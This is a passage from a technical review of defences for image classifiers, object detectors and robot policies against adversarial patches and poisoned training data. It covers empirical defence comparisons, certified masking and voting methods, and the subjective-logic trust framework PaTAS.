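Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared eleven defences on the task of finding people in photographs. They used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to make 94 kinds of patch, then pasted these into photographs to produce 94,000 images. Their main measure was average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the people and adds fewer false boxes. The table shows six of the nine defences in the main comparison.

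| Defence | How it finds the patch | Average precision | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7 | 4.6 |
| NutNet | Generative model of clean images | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | Segmentation | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | Trained patch detector | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | Sharp changes between pixels | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| SAC | Trained segmentation network | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Jedi | High entropy | 58.9 | 19.0 |

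The worst result for the defences is the lowest score for any combination of patch and detector, while the worst result without a defence is the average score for the most vulnerable detector. PAD took about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for most live uses.

NAPGuard outlined the real patches far more accurately than any other method, but NutNet left the fewest successful attacks, even though its outlines were only average. A rough outline can be enough to disable a patch, while the detector may still miss the person underneath an accurately outlined one.

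Marking too much of an image as patched can also do harm. Zheng and colleagues printed 30 kinds of patch and photographed them at different distances, angles and light levels. LGS and NAPGuard worked well on the printed patches, but PAD fell behind many other methods. It tended to mistake people for patches, so it removed the person the detector was supposed to find as well as the patch.

Patches that look like natural pictures, such as a dog or a cartoon, were the hardest to find. Against one such attack, SAC's outlines barely overlapped the patches, and the defence left average precision unchanged at 73.5. These patches also left the defences much less damage to repair, since the undefended score was more than twice the overall average.

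Zheng and colleagues argue that these failures occur because natural-looking patches differ from the ones the defences were built to recognise. Earlier researchers had attributed the failures to a lack of fine, high-contrast detail in natural-looking patches, but Zheng and colleagues found little difference in such detail between the two kinds of patch. Retraining on their larger, more varied collection also supports their explanation. On a kind of patch that was in neither training set, SAC's score rose from 4.2 to 71.3, while that of another defence, Adyolo, rose only from 18.3 to 22.4.

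### Attackers who know the defence

Each of these methods depends on a property of the patch, so an attacker who knows the method will try to hide that property without weakening the attack. How well this works depends on whether the patch needs the property to succeed.

Chou and colleagues optimised patches both to fool the classifier and to stay out of the heatmap. Even with the best balance between the two goals, only about 10% achieved both. Doan and colleagues found a similar conflict when they trained a poisoned model to hide its trigger from the heatmap. Hiding it strongly lowered the model's accuracy and the attack's success rate, and reduced average confidence to below 20%, which a defender would notice.

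STRIP's signal proved easier to hide. Gao and colleagues tested an attack in which the attacker controlled training and gave clean and triggered inputs similar entropy, and it still succeeded 99.95% of the time. The entropy of clean inputs rose above 3, close to the maximum for ten labels, so a careful defender could have spotted the manipulation. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports an attack that also keeps the entropy normal, which slightly reduces accuracy and the attack's success rate.

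In Zheng and colleagues' tests, adaptive attacks got past many of the defences. SAC and LGS were easy to bypass, LGS because a patch can be smooth and still work. Jedi held up better, apparently because patches lose strength when their entropy falls, but it protected people poorly even against non-adaptive attacks. PAD was effective and hard to bypass, but it is slow and tends to remove people.

Testing a defence only on a patch it has already seen can make it look much stronger than it is. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a patch that fooled models for infrared images 94.33% of the time. Training a model on that patch cut its success rate to 15.33%, but a new patch optimised against the retrained model succeeded 78% of the time. Repairing the image did not fully stop the attack either. Even when the repair method was given the patch's exact location, the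 attack succeeded 24.67% of the time.

### When a robot has already acted

Detecting a patch does not guarantee recovery in robots either. In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to recognise a patch from a robot policy's internal responses. When the classifier flags a patch, their method weakens one internal feature associated with patches. In simulation, with the patch appearing ten times per run, the classifier detected it 85% of the time and raised false alarms less than 1% of the time.

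The robot's success rate rose only from 26.0% to 32.4%, compared with 54.4% when there was no patch. Better detection would not have helped much. When the researchers gave the method the exact times the patch was present, the success rate was 29.2%, and with 500 runs in each condition the difference from 32.4% could be due to chance. The repair was the weak point, because turning down one feature did not restore the correct movements. Turning the feature down all the time was worse, and cut the success rate without a patch to 35.2%.

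In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of perfect patch removal by letting a patch disturb a simulated robot for a while and then deleting it. They saved the exact state of the simulation at that moment and let the same policy continue from there with a clean view and the same number of steps left. They started timing when the patch first had a sustained effect on the robot's actions.

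A robot might also fail because something blocked its view or because its movements had been inaccurate. The researchers therefore ran three comparisons from the same starting points. One used a patch with random content. The other two used no patch but added errors to the robot's movements, as large as those the adversarial patch had caused. The errors took a new random direction each time in one comparison and always the same direction in the other. The figures below show how often the robot then succeeded on a set of long tasks.

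| Disturbance ended | Adversarial patch | Random patch | Equal errors, random directions | Equal errors, one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At onset | 77.9% | 94.8% | 97.4% | 92.2% |
| 0.4 seconds later | 70.7% | 93.3% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| 0.8 seconds later | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| 2 seconds later | 36.2% | 95.7% | 89.9% | 87.0% |

Without any disturbance, the robot succeeded in all of these runs. Two seconds of the adversarial patch therefore did lasting harm that neither a blocked view nor the size of the errors can explain. Wu, Guo and colleagues don't know the cause. No object left the workspace, and every failed run ended because the robot ran out of steps, so the robot might have finished some of them with more time. But a robot at a busy workstation may not have more time, and a real one could also drop or break something.

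The researchers also retrained the policy to cope with the patch while it was still in view, and switched to the new version after a delay. On runs where the original policy succeeded 7.7% of the time, the new one succeeded 47.4% of the time after a delay of 0.4 seconds and 20.5% after 2 seconds. Two other ways of training on patched images gave similar results, so the delay mattered more than the choice of training method. SentiNet's 2.5 seconds per image would therefore be far too slow, while the few milliseconds that STRIP or Februus needs would leave most of the time for recovery. All the runs were simulated with one type of patch, and nobody has yet measured how quickly the chance of recovery falls on a real robot arm.

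## Defences with mathematical guarantees

An attacker who knows how a patch detector works can often evade it. A certified defence comes with a proof, for particular inputs, that no patch up to a stated size can change the model's answer, whatever the patch contains and wherever it is placed. The proof holds even if the attacker knows the defence and the model's weights. Methods that attach trust scores to individual features have no comparable proof.

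Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the defended model classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. Researchers calculate it from clean, labelled images, without carrying out any attack. It is a lower limit on accuracy under any attack within the stated size. For example, Xiang and colleagues tested their defence, PatchCleanser, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Accuracy was 77.2% under one attack and 69.9% under a stronger one, while certified accuracy was 63.6%. An even stronger attack within the stated size might lower the 69.9%, but not below 63.6%. Without the defence, the same two attacks cut accuracy to 1.7% and 0%.

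### Small patches and local views

In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, Levine and Feizi (2020) train a network to classify an image from one narrow column of pixels, with the rest blanked out. They run it once for every position of the column and count the votes for each label. A small patch can change only the votes from columns that it touches. Earlier smoothing methods sampled partial views at random, so their guarantees held only with high probability. This method's guarantee is exact because an image has few enough columns to try them all.

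A patch m pixels wide touches m + s − 1 columns if each column is s pixels wide. For example, in a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, a 5-pixel patch touches 8 of the 32 columns if each column is 4 pixels wide. Suppose 25 columns vote "ship" and 7 vote "bird". The attacker can switch at most 8 votes, which leaves "ship" ahead by 17 to 15. The proof therefore requires a lead of at least 2(m + s − 1) votes, or one more if a tie would go to the other label.

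Against 5 by 5 patches on CIFAR-10, this method had a certified accuracy of 57.6% and a clean accuracy of 83.8%. It did much worse on ImageNet, where a narrow strip often contains too little information to choose among 1,000 classes.

*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea inside the network. Each feature in a network's late layers has a receptive field, the region of the image that can influence it. In ResNet-50 this region is 483 by 483 pixels, larger than a typical 224 by 224 input, so one small patch can influence most of the features. PatchGuard uses networks with much smaller receptive fields, such as 17 by 17 pixels.

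The patch then reaches only a few features, but an ordinary network averages all the features, so a few enormous values can still decide the result. PatchGuard looks for a group of abnormally large values and removes it. An attacker can avoid this by keeping the values small, but they may then be too weak to change the label. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) calls PatchGuard's guarantee brittle because it disappears for patches even slightly larger than the size PatchGuard was set up for.

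### Two rounds of masking

Small receptive fields lower accuracy on clean images. PatchCleanser doesn't need them because it hides parts of the image before it reaches the network, so it works with any classifier. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the set of masks must include at least one that completely covers a patch of the assumed size, wherever the patch is.

Let n be the width of the image, p the width of the largest patch, and k the number of mask positions along each side. The spacing s between masks and the mask width m are

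s = (n − p + 1)/k, rounded up

m = p + s − 1

For a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch and six positions, s is 193/6 rounded up, which is 33, and m is 64. Counting pixels from 0, the masks start at 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. The last gap is shorter so that the final mask ends at the edge of the image. Six positions across and six down make 36 masks, the number Xiang and colleagues used in their main experiments.

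A patch that starts at pixel 32 or earlier ends at pixel 63 or earlier, so the first mask covers it. The second mask starts at pixel 33, so it covers a patch that starts there. The same reasoning applies to every pair of neighbouring masks, both across and down.

PatchCleanser then classifies an input as follows:

1. Apply each of the 36 masks separately and classify the results. If all the labels agree, return that label.
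2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the majority. Keep it in place, add each of the 36 masks in turn, and classify the results. If all 36 labels match the label from the first mask alone, return that label.
3. If no mask passes this test, return the majority label from the first round.

Suppose a patch makes the model label a photograph of a dog as "cat". In the first round, the model labels 34 masked copies "cat", one "dog" and one "fox". The mask that produced "dog" covers the patch, so the label stays "dog" whichever second mask PatchCleanser adds. The mask that produced "fox" leaves the patch visible. When PatchCleanser adds the mask that covers the patch, the label changes to "dog", so PatchCleanser rejects "fox".

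This always works if the model labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. Once a mask covers the patch, the masked image is identical to the clean image under the same mask, so the attacker can't influence its label. The first round must therefore include at least one correct label, and a unanimous label must be correct. In the second round, a wrong label always fails, because one of the added masks covers the patch and restores the correct label. If the majority label is wrong, the mask that covers the patch is among those tested in step 2 and passes, so PatchCleanser never reaches step 3 with a wrong majority label.

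To certify a test image, the defender runs the model on the clean version under every pair of masks. With 36 masks, there are 630 pairs of different masks and 36 cases where both masks are the same, which makes 666 masked images. If the model misclassifies any of them, the test image does not count towards certified accuracy, although an attack on it might still fail.

PatchCleanser had a clean accuracy of 83.9% on ImageNet when used with a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a set of small blocks), compared with 84.8% for the network alone. Certified accuracy against a 32-pixel patch was 62.1%. It ranged from 4% to 100% across classes and was generally lower for small objects, which a mask can hide completely.

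The guarantee also depends on how well the network classifies images with missing pixels, which clean accuracy does not measure. On photographs of house numbers, a ResNet had a clean accuracy of 96.6% but a certified accuracy of 0.9%. Training it on images with random squares blanked out raised certified accuracy to 65.3% and barely changed clean accuracy. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the two rounds of masking to classifiers that give an image several labels.

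### Patches outside the assumed limits

The proof fails if no single mask covers the whole patch. In the example above, a 33-pixel patch that starts at pixel 32 ends at pixel 64, one pixel beyond the first mask, and it starts one pixel before the second. The defender can use larger masks, but the network must then classify pictures with more missing. Certified accuracy on ImageNet fell to 46.1% for patches 64 pixels wide and 20.5% for patches 112 pixels wide.

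This matters for a sticker on a road sign, because the sticker's width in the camera image doubles each time the distance halves. The defender has to assume the largest size it will reach in the image. Overestimating that size hardly affects clean accuracy but lowers certified accuracy.

Masks designed for a square patch covering 1% of the image would not cover a thin strip of the same area that runs across the whole picture. Xiang and colleagues found six mask shapes that together cover every rectangle of that area. On 500 ImageNet photographs, certified accuracy was 49.8% against any such rectangle and 68.2% against the square alone.

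To defend against two patches, the defender has to apply masks in pairs and check every combination of four masks. Certified accuracy was 45.8% against two patches that each covered 1% of the image, compared with 63.2% against one patch that covered 2%. The method fails against altered pixels scattered across the image, or a faint pattern over all of it, because masks that covered them would hide most of the image.

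The guarantee also slows down prediction. With 36 masks, PatchCleanser took an average of 672 milliseconds per image on one graphics card, about 40 times as long as the network alone. Using only four larger masks cut this to 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%.

### Recovering the label in one round

Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, try to remove the second round of masking. They place masks so that any patch lies under at least k of them, with k set to 6 in the main experiments, and classify each masked copy once. If all the labels agree, CertMask returns that label. If they disagree and one label appears exactly k times, it returns that label, assuming it came from the k masks that hid the patch. Otherwise, it returns the majority label.

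Lyu and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 84.5% and a certified accuracy of 75.5% for a 2% patch on ImageNet, the latter 13.4 percentage points higher than PatchCleanser's. Their theorems establish how many masks are needed to cover a patch and where to put them, but do not establish that the counting rule returns the right label, so they do not justify calling the 75.5% certified.

Suppose six masks each cover the whole patch on a photograph of a dog, and the model labels those six masked copies "dog" and all the others "cat". CertMask correctly returns "dog" because that label appears exactly six times. But if a seventh mask covers just enough of the patch for the model to label that copy "dog" too, no label appears exactly six times, so CertMask returns the majority label, "cat".

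One round of masking can't always identify the correct label, however the labels are counted. Suppose the classifier outputs "dog" whenever a mask covers one spot, "fox" whenever a mask covers another, and "cat" otherwise. The photograph could show a dog with a patch on the first spot or a fox with a patch on the second. PatchCleanser uses a second round of masking to resolve this kind of conflict.

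A single round can still detect a patch. Xiang and colleagues measured a certified accuracy of up to 74.3% for Minority Reports, a one-round method that only detects patches. CertMask's 75.5% is so close that it may really be a rate of guaranteed detection.

The time saving is also doubtful. Lyu and colleagues' settings for this test require 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks by their own formula. PatchCleanser classifies 36 pictures when the first round is unanimous, as it usually is on clean images, and at most 1,296 when it isn't.

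### Guaranteeing a warning

Certified detection guarantees that any patch causing a wrong answer also triggers a warning. This is easier than recovering the right answer, but an attacker can stop the system from working by constantly triggering warnings.

The usual rule is to warn if any masked copy gets a different label from the whole input. The guarantee covers an image only if the model labels every masked copy of the clean version correctly. It does not cover, for example, a 50 km/h sign that the model labels as 100 when a mask hides part of it. An attacker could put a patch on that part to make the model label the whole sign and every masked copy as 100, and the defence would then give no warning.

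*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents HiCert, which covers many of these images by also using the model's confidence. HiCert certifies a clean image if every wrongly labelled masked copy has confidence below a threshold. At run time, it warns if any masked copy has a different label from the whole input or confidence below the threshold.

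To see why this works, suppose a patch causes a wrong answer. Masking the patch leaves the same picture as masking that area of the clean image. If the model labels the masked picture correctly, its label differs from the wrong answer for the whole input, and HiCert warns. If the model labels it incorrectly, its confidence is below the threshold, and HiCert also warns.

With a threshold of 0.8 and 32-pixel patches on ImageNet, certified accuracy was 82.0%, close to the clean accuracy of 82.5%, compared with 69.3% under the usual rule. However, the share of correctly classified clean images that raised a false alarm rose from 16.0% to 48.6%. As a result, the share of all images that were correctly classified, certified and free of false alarms fell from 69.3% to 42.4%.

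Certified accuracy alone is a poor measure of a detector, because a detector that warned about every input would certify every image and be useless. HiCert does exactly this when its threshold is 1. HiCert's advantage is that its answers without a warning are more reliable. On clean images, 97.5% of them were correct, against 91.3% for the usual rule. That could suit a checkpoint where a person examines everything the system flags, but it would hardly suit a car that has to act on most of its inputs.

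### Inputs that may already contain a patch

Certified accuracy measures a defence's performance on a test set. The user of a deployed model can't use it to tell whether a particular answer is safe, because PatchCleanser's check requires a clean image and its true label. The user could replace the true label with the model's own answer, but the check would then fail on any image where a patch had changed that answer, because the mask over the patch would restore the original label, which would disagree with the model's answer.

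*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a masking method that can certify such inputs. An attacked image differs from its clean original only under the patch, so restoring the original pixels is a patch-sized change. If no patch-sized change to the attacked image can alter the defended model's answer, the model must give the same answer for the clean original.

The defence now has to allow for two patches, the one already there and another that could be added elsewhere, so it uses up to four masks at once:

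1. If every copy with two masks gets the same label as the whole input, return that label. Certify it if all copies with three masks agree as well.
2. Otherwise, look for a mask whose label stays the same when any two further masks are added, and return that label. Certify it if the label also stays the same under any three further masks.
3. Otherwise, look for a pair of masks whose label stays the same under any two further masks, and return it without a certificate.
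4. If there is no such pair, return the label of the whole input without a certificate.

If the model labels a clean image correctly under every combination of four masks, MRCert returns and certifies the correct label for that image and for every version of it with one patch. On ImageNet, 38.7% of images met this condition for 16-pixel patches and 15.6% for 32-pixel patches. Four of the 64-pixel masks in the earlier example can hide almost a third of an image, so it isn't surprising that most images fail.

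Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 ImageNet photographs. Of those the undefended model then misclassified, MRCert returned and certified the correct label for 35.1% with 16-pixel patches and 24.8% with 32-pixel patches. *PatchCURE* (2023), a faster relative of PatchCleanser, recovered the correct label more often but certified none of these photographs. The ability to certify attacked inputs thus comes with a weaker defence overall.

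MRCert can certify a wrong answer. Its certificate shows that the answer matches the model's answer for the clean image, which may itself be wrong. The certificate also assumes that the input has at most one patch.

The table compares the defences on ImageNet for a square patch covering 2% of the image, or 32 by 32 pixels. The defences use different networks, so small differences between their results mean little.

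| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derandomised smoothing | 44.4% | 14.0% | Correct label |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | Correct label |
| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% | Correct label |
| CertMask | 84.5% | 75.5% | Correct label, but without a complete proof |
| HiCert, threshold 0.8 | 82.5% | 82.0% | Warning only |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | Correct label, with a certificate for the clean input |

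### A trigger in a poisoned model

Xiang and colleagues designed PatchCleanser to protect models without backdoors from adversarial patches, but its proof doesn't depend on how the model was trained. It requires only that the model classify the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. If a backdoored model does so, a trigger that fits under one mask can't change PatchCleanser's answer on that image, however strongly the model responds to the trigger, because at least one mask removes all of the trigger's pixels. The 30 by 30 pixel trigger that Saha and colleagues used, for example, would fit under one of the masks for a 32-pixel patch.

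The defender can run the check without knowing what the trigger looks like or whether there is one. An attacker might train the model to treat the blank mask itself as a trigger. The model would then give wrong answers on masked clean images, so the check would fail and certified accuracy would drop, but no image would be wrongly certified.

The guarantee still depends on three conditions. First, the images used for the check must be correctly labelled and free of the trigger. Second, the trigger must stay within the assumed size, so the guarantee does not cover Turner and colleagues' pattern in all four corners or faint patterns over the whole image. Third, the test images must be representative of those the model will later receive. An attacker who controlled training and knew the test set could make the model handle masks well on the test images alone.

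No one seems to have published PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on a poisoned model. It might be close to a clean model's, since a backdoor barely affects ordinary accuracy, but the results on house numbers show that a network can be accurate on whole images and fail on masked ones.

### Voting across separate parts of the training data

Masking protects the answer without removing the backdoor. Another kind of certificate limits what poisoned training examples can do. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each and has the models vote on every input. Each example the attacker adds goes into only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

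For this to hold, the part an example goes into must depend only on the example itself. Levine and Feizi add up its pixel values and use the total to choose a part. If they had dealt the examples out in order, one extra example could have moved all the later ones into different parts. They also fix the order of the examples within each part and the random numbers used in training, so that a model changes only if its training data change.

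Suppose 50 models vote, with 30 for "stop sign", 12 for "speed limit" and 8 split among other labels. Each vote that moves from "stop sign" to "speed limit" reduces the lead of 18 by 2. After eight changes the vote is 22 to 20, and after nine it is 21 to 21. Levine and Feizi settle ties in favour of the label that comes first in a fixed list. The answer is therefore safe against nine added or removed examples if "stop sign" comes before "speed limit" in the list, and against eight if it doesn't.

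Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes the original from one part and may add the new version to another. The same vote is therefore safe against only four altered examples under either tie rule. If an attacker can change only labels and the choice of part ignores the label, a relabelled example stays in the same part and affects one model, so the limit is again eight or nine.

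On MNIST, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added or removed training images. The figure was 20 for German traffic signs and nine for CIFAR-10. Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images in their CIFAR-10 experiments, far more than this guarantee covers. Against attackers who change only labels, a version that also trains every model on all the images without their labels raised the CIFAR-10 figure to more than 300.

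The low figure for CIFAR-10 reflects a trade-off. Splitting the training data into more parts gives the attacker more votes to overturn, but each model learns from less data and makes more mistakes. With 50 parts, each model would have only 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by training several models on each example. There may not be much more to gain from changing the voting scheme. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if its unproved conjecture is true, partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the models need as few examples as possible to learn.

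The vote also limits backdoors, because its guarantee applies to any input, including an image with a trigger on it. If the models vote 30 to 12 on such an image and the attacker added no more than eight examples, the same answer would have won had the models been trained without those examples. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this protects the user only if the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. An adversarial patch fools such models, so the vote offers no guarantee against it.

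## How trust in a feature is expressed and carried through a network

Masking and voting treat every pixel and every training example alike, because the defender doesn't know which ones an attacker has altered. But sometimes the defender has reason to trust some data less. One of a car's cameras may have a record of faults, or part of a training set may have come from a supplier with a poor reputation. PaTAS, which Ouattara and colleagues proposed in November 2025, records this knowledge as an opinion about each feature, then uses the opinions to calculate how far the prediction can be trusted. It runs alongside the neural network and doesn't change the network's answers.

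### Opinions and evidence

The opinions come from subjective logic, a version of probability theory that Audun Jøsang developed for reasoning with incomplete evidence. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (Song and Barber, 2026) describes its early use in modelling how much people trust one another online.

An opinion about a statement consists of trust t, distrust d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. In PaTAS the statement is always that reliable evidence supports some quantity, such as a pixel's value, a network weight or the final output. Each opinion also has a base rate a, the probability one would give the statement before seeing any evidence. PaTAS sets it to 0.5.

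The usual way to form an opinion is to count observations:

(t, d, u) = (r, s, W)/(W + r + s)

Here r and s are the numbers of favourable and unfavourable observations, and W is a constant, normally 2, that controls how quickly uncertainty shrinks. Eight favourable observations and no unfavourable ones give (8, 0, 2)/10, or (0.8, 0, 0.2). With no observations, the opinion is (0, 0, 1), which means complete uncertainty.

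An opinion can be reduced to an ordinary probability, its projected probability, by adding part of the uncertainty to the trust:

P = t + au

For (0.8, 0, 0.2) this gives 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. However, the single number loses information. A sensor that has been right ten times and wrong ten times has an opinion of about (0.45, 0.45, 0.09) and a projected probability of 0.5. A sensor that nobody has tested has the opinion (0, 0, 1) and the same projected probability. The owner should test the second sensor but probably replace the first, because a few more tests of the first would change little.

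### One trust node per neuron

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds the results. In the networks that Ouattara and colleagues use, most neurons then replace a negative total with zero. PaTAS gives every neuron a counterpart, a trust node, which does a parallel calculation on opinions. It uses discounting instead of multiplication by a weight, and averaging fusion instead of addition.

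Discounting weakens a report from a source that one does not fully trust. If a thermometer sometimes drifts, its reading should count for less and leave more uncertainty. In PaTAS the weight is treated like the source. If the weight's opinion has projected probability P and the input's opinion is (t, d, u), the discounted opinion is

(Pt, Pd, 1 − P(t + d))

If a weight has the opinion (0.8, 0, 0.2), P is 0.9. A fully trusted pixel, (1, 0, 0), then becomes (0.9, 0, 0.1), and a fully distrusted pixel, (0, 1, 0), becomes (0, 0.9, 0.1).

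Averaging fusion then combines the discounted opinions. For two of them,

t = (t₁u₂ + t₂u₁)/(u₁ + u₂)

u = 2u₁u₂/(u₁ + u₂)

and the formula for d has the same form as the one for t. The more certain opinion gets more weight. In the example both uncertainties are 0.1, so the result is a plain average, (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). If the second pixel had been unknown instead of distrusted, discounting would have left it at (0, 0, 1), and the fused opinion would have been about (0.82, 0, 0.18). Ignorance about half the inputs therefore costs much less trust than evidence against them.

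Subjective logic also has cumulative fusion, which adds up evidence from independent sources. Ouattara and colleagues avoid it because a neuron with many inputs would become almost certain regardless of its inputs. An uncertainty of 0.1 corresponds to 18 observations. Adding up the evidence from 784 such pixels would give 14,112 observations and an uncertainty of about 0.0001, whereas averaging keeps the uncertainty at 0.1.

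Each further layer discounts the opinion again. If the weights in the second layer also have a projected probability of 0.9, an opinion of (0.9, 0, 0.1) becomes (0.81, 0, 0.19). A deep network can therefore score lower than a shallow one with equally reliable weights. Ouattara and colleagues recommend finding a normal score for each architecture by training it once on data treated as trusted, then looking for drops from that level.

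The PaTAS discount rule is open to dispute. Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues (2013), in *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment*, describe an older rule that multiplies by the source's trust alone, which would turn the trusted pixel into (0.8, 0, 0.2). They argue that nobody should believe a report more than they trust its source, a requirement that the older rule meets and the PaTAS rule breaks. The two rules differ most for a weight with the opinion (0, 0, 1). Under the older rule, a trusted pixel that passes through this weight becomes completely uncertain, but in PaTAS it becomes (0.5, 0, 0.5). That 0.5 of trust comes from the base rate, and no evidence supports it.

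Under either rule, a fully distrusted weight turns any input into (0, 0, 1), which is complete uncertainty. Doubts about the model therefore appear in the output as uncertainty, and only distrusted inputs can produce distrust in the output.

### Learning how far to trust the weights

Training works through the data in small batches. For each batch the training algorithm calculates a gradient for every weight, which measures how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. It then adjusts each weight in proportion to its gradient. PaTAS uses the size of these corrections as evidence about the weights. Every weight starts with the opinion (0, 0, 1), and after each batch PaTAS updates it as follows:

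1. Combine the opinions about the batch's labels into one.
2. For each neuron, count the incoming weights whose gradients are smaller than a threshold ε as favourable observations and the others as unfavourable. Turn the counts into an opinion with the evidence rule.
3. Adjust this opinion for trust in the labels. With fully trusted labels it stays the same, and with fully distrusted labels it becomes (0, 0, 1).
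4. Fuse the adjusted opinion with the current opinion of each incoming weight.
5. Take the opinions about the weight's input and about the labels, and form a cautious combination with the lower trust and the higher distrust of the two. Multiply the weight's opinion by this combination.

Step 2 is based on the idea that a network that has converged should need only small corrections. If trusted data keep forcing large changes to a weight, its current value doesn't fit those data. If the labels are wrong, large corrections are little evidence about the weight, so step 3 discards them. Ouattara and colleagues write that very small gradients make a neuron trusted whatever the labels, but their algorithm and table give complete uncertainty when the labels are distrusted.

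Suppose a neuron has 784 incoming weights and 770 of them have small gradients. Step 2 produces an opinion with a trust of 0.98, a distrust of 0.02 and almost no uncertainty. Step 4 applies this opinion to all 784 weights, including the 14 with large gradients. Only step 5 can distinguish a weight attached to a patch pixel from its neighbours, and only if the opinion of that pixel is already worse than those of the neighbouring pixels.

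Multiplication in step 5 is subjective logic's version of "and". It combines two distrust values into d₁ + d₂ − d₁d₂, so distrust builds up. If each batch contributed a distrust of 0.01 and nothing else changed the opinion, distrust would reach 0.63 after 100 batches. Step 4 partly offsets this when gradients are small. Ouattara and colleagues regard the build-up as a deliberate safety feature, but acknowledge that it partly explains why distrusted data lower the scores so much more than uncertain data.

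### Following the path of one input

After training, PaTAS can score the whole network by passing a fully trusted input through all the trust nodes. It can also score a single prediction. Different images activate different neurons, so PaTAS builds a temporary trust network from only the nodes whose neurons were active for that image. The opinions about the image's pixels pass through this network and produce an opinion for each possible label. A user can read the opinion for the predicted label or fuse the opinions for all labels into one.

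A clean image can get a low score even when the prediction is correct. If an attacker mislabelled many of the 6s in the training data, the opinions about the weights that help to recognise a 6 may be poor, and the network uses those same weights for unaltered 6s.

Most neurons respond at least slightly to most images, so PaTAS can also keep only the most active ones or weight them by their activity. Convolutional networks use the same weights at every position, so for them PaTAS instead counts each filter's contribution in proportion to the share of positions where the filter responds.

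A high trust value means that, according to the opinions PaTAS received, there is good evidence for trusting the inputs and weights used to make the prediction. It is not the probability that the prediction is correct, and the network can still make an ordinary mistake on such an input.

### What the theorems prove

Ouattara and colleagues prove that a weight's opinion converges if the opinion added in step 4 eventually stops changing. For example, if that added opinion is always (0.8, 0, 0.2) and the weight starts with complete uncertainty, trust in the weight rises to 0.67, 0.75 and 0.78 in the first three updates and approaches 0.8. Later updates each remove about half of the remaining gap.

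Real training doesn't meet this condition exactly, because every batch is different. The proof also leaves out step 5, which changes the opinion again after each batch. It is still an open question whether the two steps together converge, although the scores settled into a narrow range in experiments.

The limit depends only on the evidence that keeps arriving, not on the starting opinion. This could be a weakness, because if a developer fine-tuned a poisoned model on clean, trusted data, the weights' opinions could recover within a few batches even if the backdoor remained. In the BackdoorBench tests, fine-tuning sometimes left a backdoor almost intact.

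Another theorem shows that if the opinion about every feature is (0, 0, 1), meaning complete uncertainty, the opinion about the output is the same, whatever the opinions about the weights. PaTAS therefore cannot assign any trust to an output when it has no information about the input. The calculation is symmetric, so swapping trust and distrust in every feature swaps them in the output and leaves the uncertainty unchanged. A fully trusted input therefore never produces any distrust, even in a badly poisoned model.

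These are checks that the calculation behaves consistently. They pass even when the opinions about the features are wrong, so they can't show that a high score means a sound prediction. They also don't set an upper bound on how far an attacker who poisons a given share of the data could move the score.

### Where the opinions about features come from

PaTAS needs an opinion about how far to trust every input feature and every training label, and the quality of its scores depends on these opinions. Ouattara and colleagues describe three ways to set them: using known provenance, estimating them from the data, or stating that the trustworthiness is unknown.

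Provenance is the most informative basis for trust in a feature. If a sensor has a record of correct and incorrect readings, the evidence rule turns that record into an opinion. A defender who knows which pixels a sticker covers can mark them as distrusted. However, defenders rarely know where a patch is, and if they did, they could simply mask it.

Without such knowledge, the defender can estimate opinions from the data. For pixels, Ouattara and colleagues measure how well each value fits that pixel's usual values in clean training images. For labels, the defender can ask several people to label the same image. *Quantifying Dataset Trustworthiness from Labeling Bias Using Subjective Logic* (Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues, 2025) applies the evidence rule to CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs each labelled by about 50 people. If 46 people agree with the chosen label and 4 disagree,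 the opinion is (46, 4, 2)/52, or about (0.885, 0.077, 0.038).

More votes reduce the uncertainty. With five votes per image the average opinion was (0.69, 0.02, 0.29), and with 50 it was (0.92, 0.04, 0.04). Ouattara and colleagues also report that trust was perfectly correlated with agreement among the labellers. This follows from the formula, because with a fixed number of votes trust is proportional to the share of labellers who agree.

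Votes on the labels could expose the simplest kind of poisoning. If an attacker pastes a patch on a 3 and labels it 7, most people will still call it a 3, and the label will get a high distrust score. Votes would not help against a clean-label attack such as the one by Turner and colleagues, because people would agree with the labels. To detect that attack, the patch would have to lower the opinions about the pixels.

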